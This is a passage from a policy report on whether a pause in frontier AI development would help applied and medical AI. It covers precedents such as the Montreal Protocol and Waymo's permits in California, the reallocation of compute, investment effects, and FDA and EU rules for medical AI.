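Monthly patent applications rose gradually after the treaty. They should have jumped within months if companies had been hiding finished substitutes until the treaty made them valuable. The American manufacturers DuPont and Allied probably had a head start, because they filed some influential patents within weeks, but they filed most of theirs after 1989. The discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica had alarmed the public, but pressure from consumers seems unlikely to explain the whole rise. Patents also rose for almost all of the six substitutes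 that had only industrial uses, which few consumers would have known about.

The treaty also drew in new companies. Of the 566 firms that patented substitutes after 1987, 87% had never done so before, and these newcomers produced 43% of the patents. Dugoua did not measure what the firms would otherwise have worked on, so some of this research may have replaced other useful projects.

The Montreal Protocol was likely to prompt a strong response from industry for two reasons. Customers still needed to keep food cold and clean microchips, so companies that replaced CFCs could expect a large market. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that had not joined, so companies that invested in substitutes had less reason to fear that foreign rivals would undercut them with CFCs.

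A frontier pause would put less pressure on customers to switch products, because most designs would let them keep the AI models they already use. The pressure would be strongest where existing models are not good enough but a specialised model could do the job, as might happen in parts of biology. A company that had hoped to design molecules with the next frontier model might pay for a biology model instead. A pause would do much less to raise demand for mammogram software, which is not a substitute for a frontier model.

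The treaty also affected medicine directly, because asthma inhalers used CFCs to propel the drug. Governments exempted inhalers until companies had developed replacements. One of the most cited patents in Dugoua's sample combines a CFC substitute with salbutamol, a common asthma drug. American patients then paid more, because the new inhalers were patented and the old ones had cheap generic versions. Anupam Jena and colleagues found that insured patients paid an average of $13.60 for a salbutamol inhaler in 2004 and $25 just after the United States banned the CFC version at the end of 2008.

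### Driverless cars in California

Driverless taxis, an application of AI, grew quickly in California under strict rules specific to their sector. Companies need permission from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars are safe enough for public roads, and where and in what conditions they may drive. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) then reviews the company's plan for keeping passengers safe and decides whether the company may charge for rides.

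The DMV's rules for testing cars without a driver took effect in April 2018. That October it gave the first permit to Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, as Frost (2018), in *Waymo gets permission for fully-driverless vehicle testing on public roads in California*, reports. Waymo then took almost five years to win approval for a full paid service. A letter from a CPUC official, Huneycutt (2026), in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, gives the dates of each approval:

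| Area | Waymo applied to the CPUC | CPUC staff or commissioners approved |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | December 2022 | August 2023 |
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 2024 | March 2024 |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | March 2025 | May 2025 |
| More of northern and southern California, with a new vehicle | January 2026 | August 2026 |

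The first expansions took about two months or less, because Waymo only had to update a plan that the CPUC had already accepted. The 2026 application took more than six months, partly because officials asked for more detail on keeping unaccompanied children out of the cars and on protecting passengers during events such as power cuts.

Waymo completed 13.8 million trips in California between August 2023 and December 2025, according to Abdelhalim's *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles*. Trips grew by an average of 15% a month, doubling about every five months. Growth reached 50% a month in mid-2024, when Waymo expanded in Los Angeles and ended its waiting list in San Francisco, so permits and the company's own limits had probably been limiting trips. By August 2026, Waymo had about 3,000 cars across the United States and had completed more than 20 million trips, according to Electrek (2026).

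The rules can explain only part of this success. Waymo's engineers had been working on driverless cars since 2009, with money from one of the world's richest companies. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public around Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020, almost three years before its full paid service in San Francisco. Arizona's rules were much lighter, although its wide, dry streets are also easier to drive on. California's strict rules may therefore have delayed Waymo's service there, but they did not stop it from becoming large.

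Local opposition did not stop it either, because California gave cities no veto. European countries, by contrast, could keep out GM crops that EU scientists considered safe. CPUC records show that San Francisco's transport agencies asked the commission to suspend the 2023 approvals. In 2026 San Diego's transit authority objected that stalled cars could block its trams and that taxi drivers would lose work, and asked for local governments to have a say. The CPUC's staff replied that the commission had already settled these questions and that road safety was a matter for the DMV. Waymo also had some popular support. The 29 organisations and individuals that backed its application included groups for blind people and opponents of drunk driving.

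California has twice restricted driverless cars sharply without closing the industry. In October 2023, a car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of withholding video of the incident. Cruise never resumed its driverless service in the state, but the CPUC approved Waymo's expansion into Los Angeles about four months later. Waymo could point to its own safety record, and it suffered much less from Cruise's failure than gene therapy companies did from one another's.

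On 11 November 2026, the DMV imposed the second restriction, barring Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. On 5 November, three of the cars had entered a closed construction area on Highway 101, and the next day another had tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt on Highway 101 and that there had been no collision.

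Waymo had already suspended freeway trips in May over the same problem. In June it told federal regulators about more than a dozen earlier incidents in which its cars had entered closed work zones, and it resumed freeway trips later in the year. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV now wants proof that the cars can reliably recognise construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has given no date for a decision.

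The narrow ban still let Waymo carry passengers on city streets and test on freeways with a trained specialist at the wheel. But the company also stopped driverless freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that freeways had been open to its passengers in only five areas. Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Even if that is right, a good average safety record did not prevent a ban over a repeated failure in one setting.

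A health regulator could respond similarly to a faulty medical tool by withdrawing it from one use and leaving the others. If mammogram software worked well for most women but poorly for those with breast implants, the regulator could require two radiologists to read the scans for that group alone. It would need to hear about failures quickly, as the DMV did, but diagnostic errors are much harder to spot than a car in a construction zone.

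### What decided each outcome

Four cases are too few to measure how much each influence matters, and several changed at once in every case. The most plausible explanations are:

| Case | What most likely decided the outcome | What else mattered |
|---|---|---|
| GM crops in the EU | Public rejection | National vetoes, years of legal uncertainty |
| American drones | A more lenient rule | A clearer rule, cheaper drones |
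| Ozone-depleting chemicals | A strict limit on a product that customers had to replace | Known substitutes, restrictions on trade |
| Driverless cars in California | A service that worked and that passengers wanted | Strict but passable permits, no local veto |

Clear rules seem to help once a regulator is willing to approve a product and customers want it, but clarity alone does not explain the differences. The EU's rules were detailed by 2004, yet hardly anyone planted new crops. Part 107 was as clear about night flights as about daytime ones, but businesses mostly flew drones by day until the FAA relaxed the rule. Waymo had a willing regulator and interested customers, and its business grew under much stricter conditions than drone pilots faced.

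Strict rules had opposite effects depending on what customers could use instead. A strict limit on CFCs increased research because people still needed refrigerators and companies had promising replacements. The EU's strict rules on GM crops did not create a comparable market, since farmers could keep planting ordinary maize and shoppers were content to buy it. Hospitals are often more like these farmers, because a clinic that does not buy an AI tool can usually continue with its existing staff and methods.

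## Whether money and computing power would move to applied AI

Supporters of a pause expect it to make AI tools cheaper, because chips and money that now go into frontier research would become available for other uses. A clinic that can manage without an AI tool might still buy one if the price fell far enough. The shift to other uses is easier to check for chips than for money, because a company that has already bought chips will want to use them for something, whereas investors can take their money out of AI altogether.

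### Moving chips from research to customers

The most explicit plan for moving computing power is the proposal by Larsen and Dean to cap the share that a company uses for capabilities research. To make the cap enforceable, each company would log and classify every job that runs on its chips. Their example of an imaginary company shows where the computing power would go:

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
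|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Safety and other research | 4% | 11% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customers would get about 2.7 times as much computing power as before. These figures are only examples, but they are not far from real ones. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses Anthropic's accounts to calculate that at most 38% of the company's computing budget went to paying customers in 2025, and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. Going from 27% to 51% would multiply the share by about 1.9. The true gain could be smaller, because Larsen and Dean also count free users as customers.

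An earlier version of the plan, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, would set a minimum share of computing power for serving customers instead of a maximum for research. Companies might have to use 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for published safety research. Raising the minimum for customers to 100% would amount to a pause, and any chips not needed to serve them would have to stand idle. To stop companies from disguising research as work for customers, the plan would forbid them to train on customers' data. That could slow the improvement of some medical products, since a frontier company could not train its models on doctors' corrections to the drafts they produce.

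It is also unclear how easily chips can switch between uses. Gan quotes Anthropic describing its computing power as "a single, fungible pool", but also warning that it could end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs. Gan therefore models both extremes, in which customers can use all or none of the computing power freed from research.

Even if every chip could switch, the gain would come only once, while the total amount of computing power has been growing very fast. Gan assumes that it doubles every six months. Anthropic's spending on computing has grown at about that rate, from $4.4 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $18.8 billion in the same months of 2026, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Some of that increase reflects higher prices. The next table gives customers' computing power as a multiple of what they had at the start:

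| Scenario | At once | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause, total doubles every 6 months | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Chips shift to customers, total still doubles every 6 months | 2.7 | 10.7 | 43 |
| Chips shift to customers, total doubles every year | 2.7 | 5.4 | 10.7 |
| Chips shift to customers, total stops growing | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

If a pause halved the growth rate, customers would be better off for about 17 months and worse off after that. If it stopped growth completely, they would be better off for less than nine months. This assumes that customers would keep a constant share without a pause. If companies racing to build self-improving AI would instead have taken a growing share, as supporters of a narrow pause expect, the benefit would last longer. But the effect of a pause on computing power depends heavily on whether companies continue to build data centres, which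 in turn depends on investors.

### Whether medicine is short of computing power

Frontier companies are certainly short of computing power. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* estimates that demand for tokens, the fragments of words that language models process, is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. In the third quarter Anthropic used $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which the company said "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its longer contracts (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026).

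Medicine's present needs are small by comparison. Americans make about a billion visits to doctors' offices a year. If a language model processed 50,000 tokens per visit, enough to read a long record and draft the notes, the bill at $5 per million tokens would be $250 million a year. That is about 1.5% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter alone.

Drug developers use little computing power by frontier standards. Google DeepMind trained its protein model AlphaFold 2 in about 11 days on 128 cores of its own chips. In October 2025 the drug company Eli Lilly announced a supercomputer with 1,016 Nvidia chips, which it called the most powerful owned by any drug company. Frontier companies use hundreds of thousands of chips. A drug company with Lilly's budget can therefore buy the chips it needs even if frontier research continues, but a university laboratory may find it much harder to compete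 for them.

This could change if hospitals began to use agents. An agent that searches a patient's whole history, checks the literature and reviews its own work might use 100 times as many tokens as a model that drafts notes. On the same assumptions, such agents would cost $25 billion a year. Computing power would then seriously constrain medical AI, and shifting chips to customers would help. But the best models often fail at such work today, so a pause might free computing power for medical agents while delaying the models that could make them reliable.

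Prices would have to fall for customers to buy all the extra capacity. Gan cites estimates that when token prices fall 10%, customers soon buy slightly more than 10% more tokens. To sell 2.7 times as many, companies would have to cut prices by roughly 60%. Companies with customers on waiting lists or usage limits could first sell some of the capacity at existing prices. Overall, though, companies would have more customers but not much more revenue, which would weaken their reasons to build.

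### A moratorium on data centres

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, would limit inference as well as training. It would stop the construction or upgrading of any site used for the "development or operation" of AI models at scale. It would also cover sites above 20 megawatts that have liquid cooling or can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack, whatever they run. A large data centre that stores hospital records could therefore fall under the ban.

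The ban on upgrades could do more harm to applied AI than the ban on new buildings. Companies can serve more customers from an existing site by installing more efficient chips, but the bill does not define upgrading narrowly enough to make clear that they could still do so. It also does not define "at scale", so a drug company planning a supercomputer like Lilly's might need a lawyer to say whether it was legal, even though Lilly's is probably well below 20 megawatts.

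The bill would not require companies to move chips from research to customers. Hospitals might be able to outbid other customers, but they would be competing for a nearly fixed supply. Hospitals abroad could suffer too, because the bill would ban exports of American chips for large-scale AI use to countries without comparable laws.

The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws on product safety, jobs, the sharing of AI's profits, electricity bills and the environment, and expressly lifted it, which could take many years. Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June 2026, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Three months earlier, WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) had described the proposal as unlikely to advance in either chamber.

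### Releasing a model before it builds the next one

Amodei's waiting period would delay a new model's use in AI research but would not require the company to sell it to anyone. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) proposes adding such a requirement, under which no model could help build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days.

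Patel's main concern is safety, but his rule would also affect applied AI. He expects the leading companies to keep their best models to themselves as AI research speeds up. Releasing a model takes a lot of work that doesn't help the company build a better one, including work on safeguards, interfaces, cloud services, legal questions and skills such as making slides. A company that expected to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first might decide that serving current customers was not worth this work. Patel's rule would make it do the work anyway, so hospitals and drug companies could use models that they might otherwise never get.

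Some people object that the best models are too dangerous to release. Patel replies that a company that cannot trust a model with the public should not let that model build its successor. He would also give companies time to add safeguards, and he suggests that released models might refuse to do frontier AI research.

The rule would guarantee access to a model but not enough computing power to use it. Unless regulators set a minimum, a company could comply while charging a very high price or offering very little capacity. Ninety days is also too short for a clinical trial, so the rule would help a chemist who can try a new model the same afternoon much more than a hospital that has to test one on patients.

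### The investment-collapse argument

Critics of a pause think that money would leave AI instead of moving to applied uses. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht argues that banning data centre construction would mean "a crash of the AI market", and that investors who lost money once might not return. Others might then take over, possibly in less democratic countries. This argument depends on the claim that investors are paying for the models they expect in a few years, so existing models alone could not justify the spending.

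Anthropic's accounts give some support to this. Rijo reports that the company has committed to spending about $895 billion over the next two decades, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's plan to sell shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as Anthropic's core business plan. He also reads the company as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals without it. A binding pause would remove the prospect that investors are being asked to pay for, but it would also stop the rivals, so Anthropic would not fall behind them for that reason.

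Existing models already bring in a lot of revenue. In July 2026, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) put the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at a rate of about $100 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. It made an operating loss of $567 million, which *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) attributes mainly to expensive short-term computing power and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations.

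Anthropic could probably survive a pause if its customers stayed. Its commitments come to about $45 billion a year if spread evenly over 20 years, and its revenue at the third quarter's rate would be $68 billion a year. That would leave $23 billion a year for other costs, and the company also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. If paying customers still accounted for no more than 27% of its computing costs, it was spending at most $2.7 billion a quarter on computing to serve them. A company like this could become very profitable by doing less research. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) suggests that a pause would give overstretched laboratories a chance to do that.

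The weak point is the assumption that customers would stay and keep paying the same prices. Developers below the limit would catch up during a pause, giving customers less reason to pay extra for the leading models. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts already reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. The payments on Anthropic's commitments may also be very uneven. A competitor with larger losses or less cash could fail even if Anthropic survived.

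A fall in prices that hurt frontier companies would help hospitals, at least for a while. If a frontier company went bankrupt, its creditors would probably rent out or sell its chips. Similarly, after the telecoms crash of the early 2000s, other businesses cheaply used fibre-optic cables that failed companies had laid. But chips go out of date much faster than cables, so a collapse might give applied AI a few years of cheap computing power followed by a shortage.

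A collapse could also hurt health care by damaging the wider economy. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that AI-related investment contributed almost 40% of American economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025. If that investment fell suddenly, some workers would lose their jobs and employer health insurance, and governments would collect less tax. Hospitals would probably put off buying new software, even if it was cheap.

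### Where the money would go

A small part of the money spent on frontier AI would make a big difference to medical companies. American digital health start-ups raised $6.4 billion in the first half of 2025, according to Rock Health, which tracks investment in the sector. Companies that use AI received 62% of that, or about $4 billion. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. One percent of what it spent in the first nine months of that year would pay for 18 clinical trials costing $10 million each.

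Those who fund frontier AI have no particular reason to put the money a pause saves them into medicine. A cloud company that cancels a data centre can buy back shares, pay a dividend or build something else. A fund that invests in AI models may know little about clinical trials or how insurers set prices. Medical companies would attract more of this money only if their prospects improved, or if investors had nowhere better to put it. Cheaper computing power would improve those prospects slightly, but a pause would do nothing by itself about the payment problems that keep hospitals from using clinical AI.

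A pause might make frontier companies more likely to put money into medicine. If they could no longer win customers with better models, they might build better products for particular industries, which fits Thompson's view that they have fallen behind their own products. Medicine would compete with banking, law and programming, where a company can often sell a product without first testing it in a trial. Frontier companies would therefore probably start with hospital administration rather than diagnosis.

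### How markets reacted to the calls for pacing

Share prices hint at what investors expect. On 14 September 2026, the first trading day after Amodei's essay, Nvidia's shares fell by 3.3%, AMD's by 4%, and those of the memory-chip makers Micron and Sandisk by about 5%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). Technology shares as a whole fell much less. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq index fell by 1%, while The News International reports that a fund tracking the index closed down 0.5%.

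Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, reports that shares in Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet, some of the largest buyers of chips, rose as investors separated companies that need AI spending to continue from those that could profit by cutting it. This is evidence against a general collapse, since investors did not treat a slowdown as bad for every company in AI. But it does not support the argument that the money would move to applied AI. If investors had expected Microsoft to spend all its savings on applied AI, the prospect of lower spending would have given them less reason to buy its shares.

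Shares probably fell less than they would in a real pause, because Amodei had no power to impose a slowdown and President Trump rejected the idea. If traders thought the calls had made a slowdown only ten percentage points more likely, a 3.3% fall would imply a fall of about 33% if a slowdown became certain. That figure is only an illustration, because nobody knows how traders judged the chances, and other news also moves shares.

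None of these companies works mainly in medicine. A chipmaker loses sales if frontier companies train fewer models, while a company that sells software for reading scans may benefit from cheaper chips. Evidence on applied AI would have to come from comparing medical AI companies with other health companies on the same day, so that general health care news did not distort the result.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

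Italy's temporary loss of access to ChatGPT in 2023 is the nearest thing to a natural experiment. At the end of March, the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data because it doubted that the company had a legal basis for doing so and because ChatGPT did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access from Italy and restored it on 28 April, after changing its privacy information and adding an age check.

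David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, economists at Monash University, compared programmers in Italy with programmers in other European countries before and after the ban. In their first paper, which followed more than 8,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub, Italians' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. Italians also used tools for bypassing internet restrictions more, which probably helps explain the recovery.

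Their later paper, which covered more than 36,000 users, had more mixed results. Less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code after losing access to the chatbot, perhaps because they had been spending time on its poor suggestions. Experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks.

Jeremy Bertomeu, Yupeng Lin and colleagues compared the shares of Italian companies whose work was more exposed to generative AI with those of less exposed companies. The more exposed group's shares did about 9% worse during the ban, a surprisingly large effect for a four-week interruption that many people could evade. Investors may have feared a longer ban or stricter rules to come, or the two groups may have differed in other ways that mattered that month.

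These studies have little bearing on a pause in research, which would leave people with the tools they already have. They are more relevant to measures that would take a tool out of service, such as a cap that also applied to existing models. If the 9% figure is right, it also suggests that investors can mark down companies that merely use AI when a government restricts one supplier.

### Gains and losses under each design

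For applied AI, the five designs would probably have the following effects:

| Design | Computing power | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training | More at first, if companies keep their chips | Could rise or fall, depending on how long investors expect the cap to last |
| Waiting period before self-improvement | Little change | Little change |
| Shift of chips to customers | The largest early gain, which could later become a loss if construction slows | More effort by frontier companies to find customers, but lower prices |
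| Data-centre moratorium | Less than without it, and increasingly so | Probably less, especially for products that need a lot of inference |
| Treaty halting advanced development | More at first, then less if limits reach smaller computers | The greatest risk of a collapse |

Patel's rule would improve the outcome during the waiting period by giving customers earlier access to new models. Shifting chips to applied AI would help it for longer if companies had good reasons to keep building, such as a published end date for the cap. Users who already pay by the token are the most likely to gain, including hospitals that use chatbots to write letters and laboratories that use them to write code. A company waiting for an insurer to pay for its diagnostic tool would gain very little from cheaper chips.

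## Whether a pause would settle the rules for medical AI

Lawmakers could halt frontier training for two years without changing any medical rule, although supporters of a pause also expect governments to use the time to write clear rules and so attract investors who are now waiting. A frontier pause would come from a national legislature or a treaty, while the rules that matter most to a medical company come from the FDA, the EU and individual American states.

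In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei treats rules for frontier models separately from rules for medicine. He calls for mandatory tests of frontier models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. In medicine, he worries more that regulators will delay good products. He wants agencies such as the FDA to prepare standards for accepting AI simulations in place of some animal and human tests. The FDA could start preparing those standards without a pause.

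### American rules

The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, most of which read images, so a company with a new tool for reading mammograms has many precedents to follow. A company using generative AI, which produces open-ended text or images, has almost none. The US health department told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised a generative device. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from the consultancy Innolitics, points to an UpDoc product cleared in December 2025 that uses a language model to talk with patients but follows a fixed protocol. The two accounts probably differ over what counts as a generative device.

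In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper proposing to rank generative AI products by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong answer could do. A product that suggests a cream for poison ivy would rank low, and one that advises a patient to change an insulin dose would rank high. The agency would assess products roughly as medical boards assess doctors, with standard tests of knowledge and safe behaviour, then checks on realistic cases, then monitoring in use.

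Companies cannot rely on any of this yet. On its page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA states that the paper is not guidance, changes no policy and leaves open whether the agency has the legal powers it would need. The paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI during the fiscal year that ends in September 2027, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026). It also hopes to finish guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime, which it first drafted in January 2025. In *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), lawyers at the firm Covington warn that formal policy on generative AI could take months or years. They note that the FDA's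 earlier work on AI devices began with a discussion paper in 2019 and that the main guidance took years to follow.

Some companies are waiting for FDA guidance. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device makers, told MedTech Dive that many are building tools that avoid FDA review because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig". The head of Aidoc, which sells software for reading scans, called guidance helpful but not critical. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which lobbies for the companies concerned, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a badly calibrated framework could discourage investment. Stern found that FDA guidance could reduce this kind of uncertainty, which only the FDA can resolve.

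Software that advises clinicians may be exempt from medical device rules. To qualify under a 2016 law, it must not analyse medical images, and clinicians must be able to check the reasons for its advice, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its reading of this law. It now tolerates software that gives a single recommendation if only one is "clinically appropriate", but Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the agency did not define the term. The FDA also no longer counts a high level of automation or an urgent decision against a product, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*. It made these changes without asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual. A future FDA could presumably reverse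 them as quickly.

States also set rules. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed professional to make the decision when an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. Clinics there must also tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about their care and no professional reviewed it. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI therapy without a licensed professional. These rules can conflict with federal policy. The FDA has admitted Limbic, whose voice agent provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone, to a pilot that exempts companies from prior authorisation while they collect data, but the same service could still be illegal in Illinois. State laws on frontier AI, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require developers to disclose safety procedures but do not govern which medical products may be sold.

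### Europe and Britain

In the EU, a medical product that contains AI generally must comply with two laws. The Medical Device Regulation covers its safety and performance. The AI Act adds duties on matters such as data quality and human oversight for "high-risk" systems, which include most AI devices that need an outside assessment.

In July 2026 the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI. They will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028, according to a summary by the European Parliament. The second date is a year later than in the original law. The change appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The duties for stand-alone systems would have begun nine days later.

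The delay left unsettled how the two laws fit together. In March the Parliament had proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act that mostly leaves them to their own sector's rules, according to IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced* reports that the deal reached in May exempted machinery in this way but not medical devices. The negotiators left the overlap to a separate revision of device law. The European Commission's December 2025 proposal for that revision would make the device rules the main framework, as Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains. A company starting a three-year project in 2026 therefore knew the deadline but could not be sure which duties would apply when it finished.

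Britain is also reviewing its rules, which are based on medical device regulations from 2002. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up a national commission in September 2025 to advise on new rules for AI in health care, with recommendations due in 2026. The MHRA also runs AI Airlock, a scheme in which companies work through regulatory problems with officials while testing their products.

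A frontier pause would leave most of these questions open:

| Open question | Who decides | What a frontier pause would change |
|---|---|---|
| Does a piece of advisory software count as a device? | FDA | Nothing |
| What evidence does a generative device need? | FDA | Little, though testers would have fewer new models to assess |
| Which duties will apply to AI devices in the EU? | EU legislators | Nothing |
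| May software provide therapy? | State legislatures | Nothing |
| How often will a supplier replace the model inside a product? | Frontier company | Replacements would slow |
| Will that model stay on sale? | Frontier company, and perhaps the body enforcing the pause | Could become more or less certain |

A pause would probably not free up much of medical regulators' time. The FDA's device staff do not oversee frontier training, so halting it would not reduce their work. A new agency to enforce the pause might even compete with them for the few officials who understand AI.

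### Testing a model before its supplier replaces it

A pause could help most with what regulators call the moving-target problem, in which a product may change before anyone has finished testing it. *AI's Rapid Rise in Medicine Sparks a Call for Guardrails* (Handler, 2025) describes a report from a meeting of more than sixty experts convened by the medical journal JAMA. According to the report, a hospital's sepsis algorithm can change every week and a generative model every day. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, also says in the report that no American health system can currently validate an algorithm once it is in use.

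Frontier companies replace models much faster than clinical researchers can test them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and researchers had tested at least five successors by late 2026, or roughly one every ten weeks. At that rate, if a developer spent a year enrolling patients, three months analysing the results and three months waiting for the FDA, its supplier would release seven newer models before the product reached the market. The problem is much smaller for products that do not need a trial, because tests on stored records take weeks.

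It is also smaller when a company owns the model inside its product. Most authorised AI devices use specialised models, and their makers decide when to update them. In the United States they can get changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which describes the expected changes, the tests each new version must pass and the risks involved. If a company retrains its mammogram software for a new scanner as planned and the software passes those tests, it can release the update without another application. A change outside the plan, such as using the software on a different organ, may still need one. The FDA accepted the first such plans in 2020, before Congress had expressly authorised them or the agency had issued guidance. The AI Act similarly lets companies make changes they specified in their original assessment.

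These plans work less well when a product relies on another company's general-purpose model, because the supplier can change it without the device maker's agreement. The FDA asks in its discussion paper how device makers should detect and respond to such changes. It suggests running the original tests again, and letting frontier companies file confidential information about their models, including promises to announce updates. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device makers, has proposed repeating a product's tests every night in case the supplier changed the model without notice. It also advises companies to negotiate a contract that fixes the model version.

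The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This would suit products that change often. But Lenz (2026) writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the agency has made similar offers for other devices and has been reluctant to follow through. Lenz adds that current quality rules require new checks when a design changes, but a generative product's performance may drift without any deliberate change.

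A two-year halt to frontier training would let the developer in the example finish its trial while its model was still among the best available. The benefit would be real but limited, because suppliers could still adjust existing models to cut costs or block dangerous requests, and a stricter filter might make a medical product refuse questions it used to answer. Suppliers could also withdraw a model that was expensive to run, though they would have less reason to with nothing newer to sell. Makers of specialised tools would keep updating them. The FDA would still need rules for updates, because replacements would resume after the pause.

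### How a pause could add uncertainty

A pause would introduce new rules, and a medical company would have to work out whether they applied to its product. Earlier proposals leave it unclear whether they would cover large biology models or upgrades to data centres. A pause could also delay repairs. If a device maker found that its product missed signs of stroke because of a fault in the underlying general-purpose model, the FDA would want a correction. But if the pause covered further training of existing models, the model's supplier might need permission from a second agency before making it.

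Companies would also lobby for exemptions. A frontier company could describe almost any large model as useful for biology, so officials would have to judge each claim to a medical exemption. Investors might wait for the outcome because, as with any unsettled rule, waiting would let them decide with more information. This can take years. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, but medical companies learned only in May 2026 that they would not get the same exemption as machine makers.

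Bostrom's full list of ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong has fourteen entries. Six of them could affect medical companies fairly directly:

| What could go wrong | Possible effect on a medical company |
|---|---|
| Badly designed rules add costs without reducing the real dangers | Extra paperwork for low-risk products |
| Development continues underground or in less cooperative countries | Better models exist, but hospitals cannot lawfully use them |
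| Governments exempt national security work | Military projects take engineers and chips |
| The economy falls into recession | Hospitals postpone purchases |
| Chips and methods keep improving, so AI leaps ahead when the pause ends | A newly approved product soon looks outdated |
| A temporary pause becomes permanent, formally or in practice | Developers never get a better general-purpose model |

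The other eight are mostly political. Governments might pause too early and then be less willing to pause again when it mattered. If governments ignored the warnings and no catastrophe followed, people might stop listening to those who gave them. The campaign could sharpen rivalry between countries, drive some activists to violence, or lead AI companies to play down the risks together. Members of an international agreement could be tempted to cheat, and enforcing a pause could require oppressive controls. A pause would also prolong dangers that more advanced AI might have reduced.

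One supporter of a pause called most of this list straw men, because several items describe a failed pause and a successful one would avoid them. That is a fair reply to the claim that pausing is a bad idea in principle, but it is less reassuring to an investor, who has to decide before knowing whether the pause will succeed.

### Would a temporary pause end?

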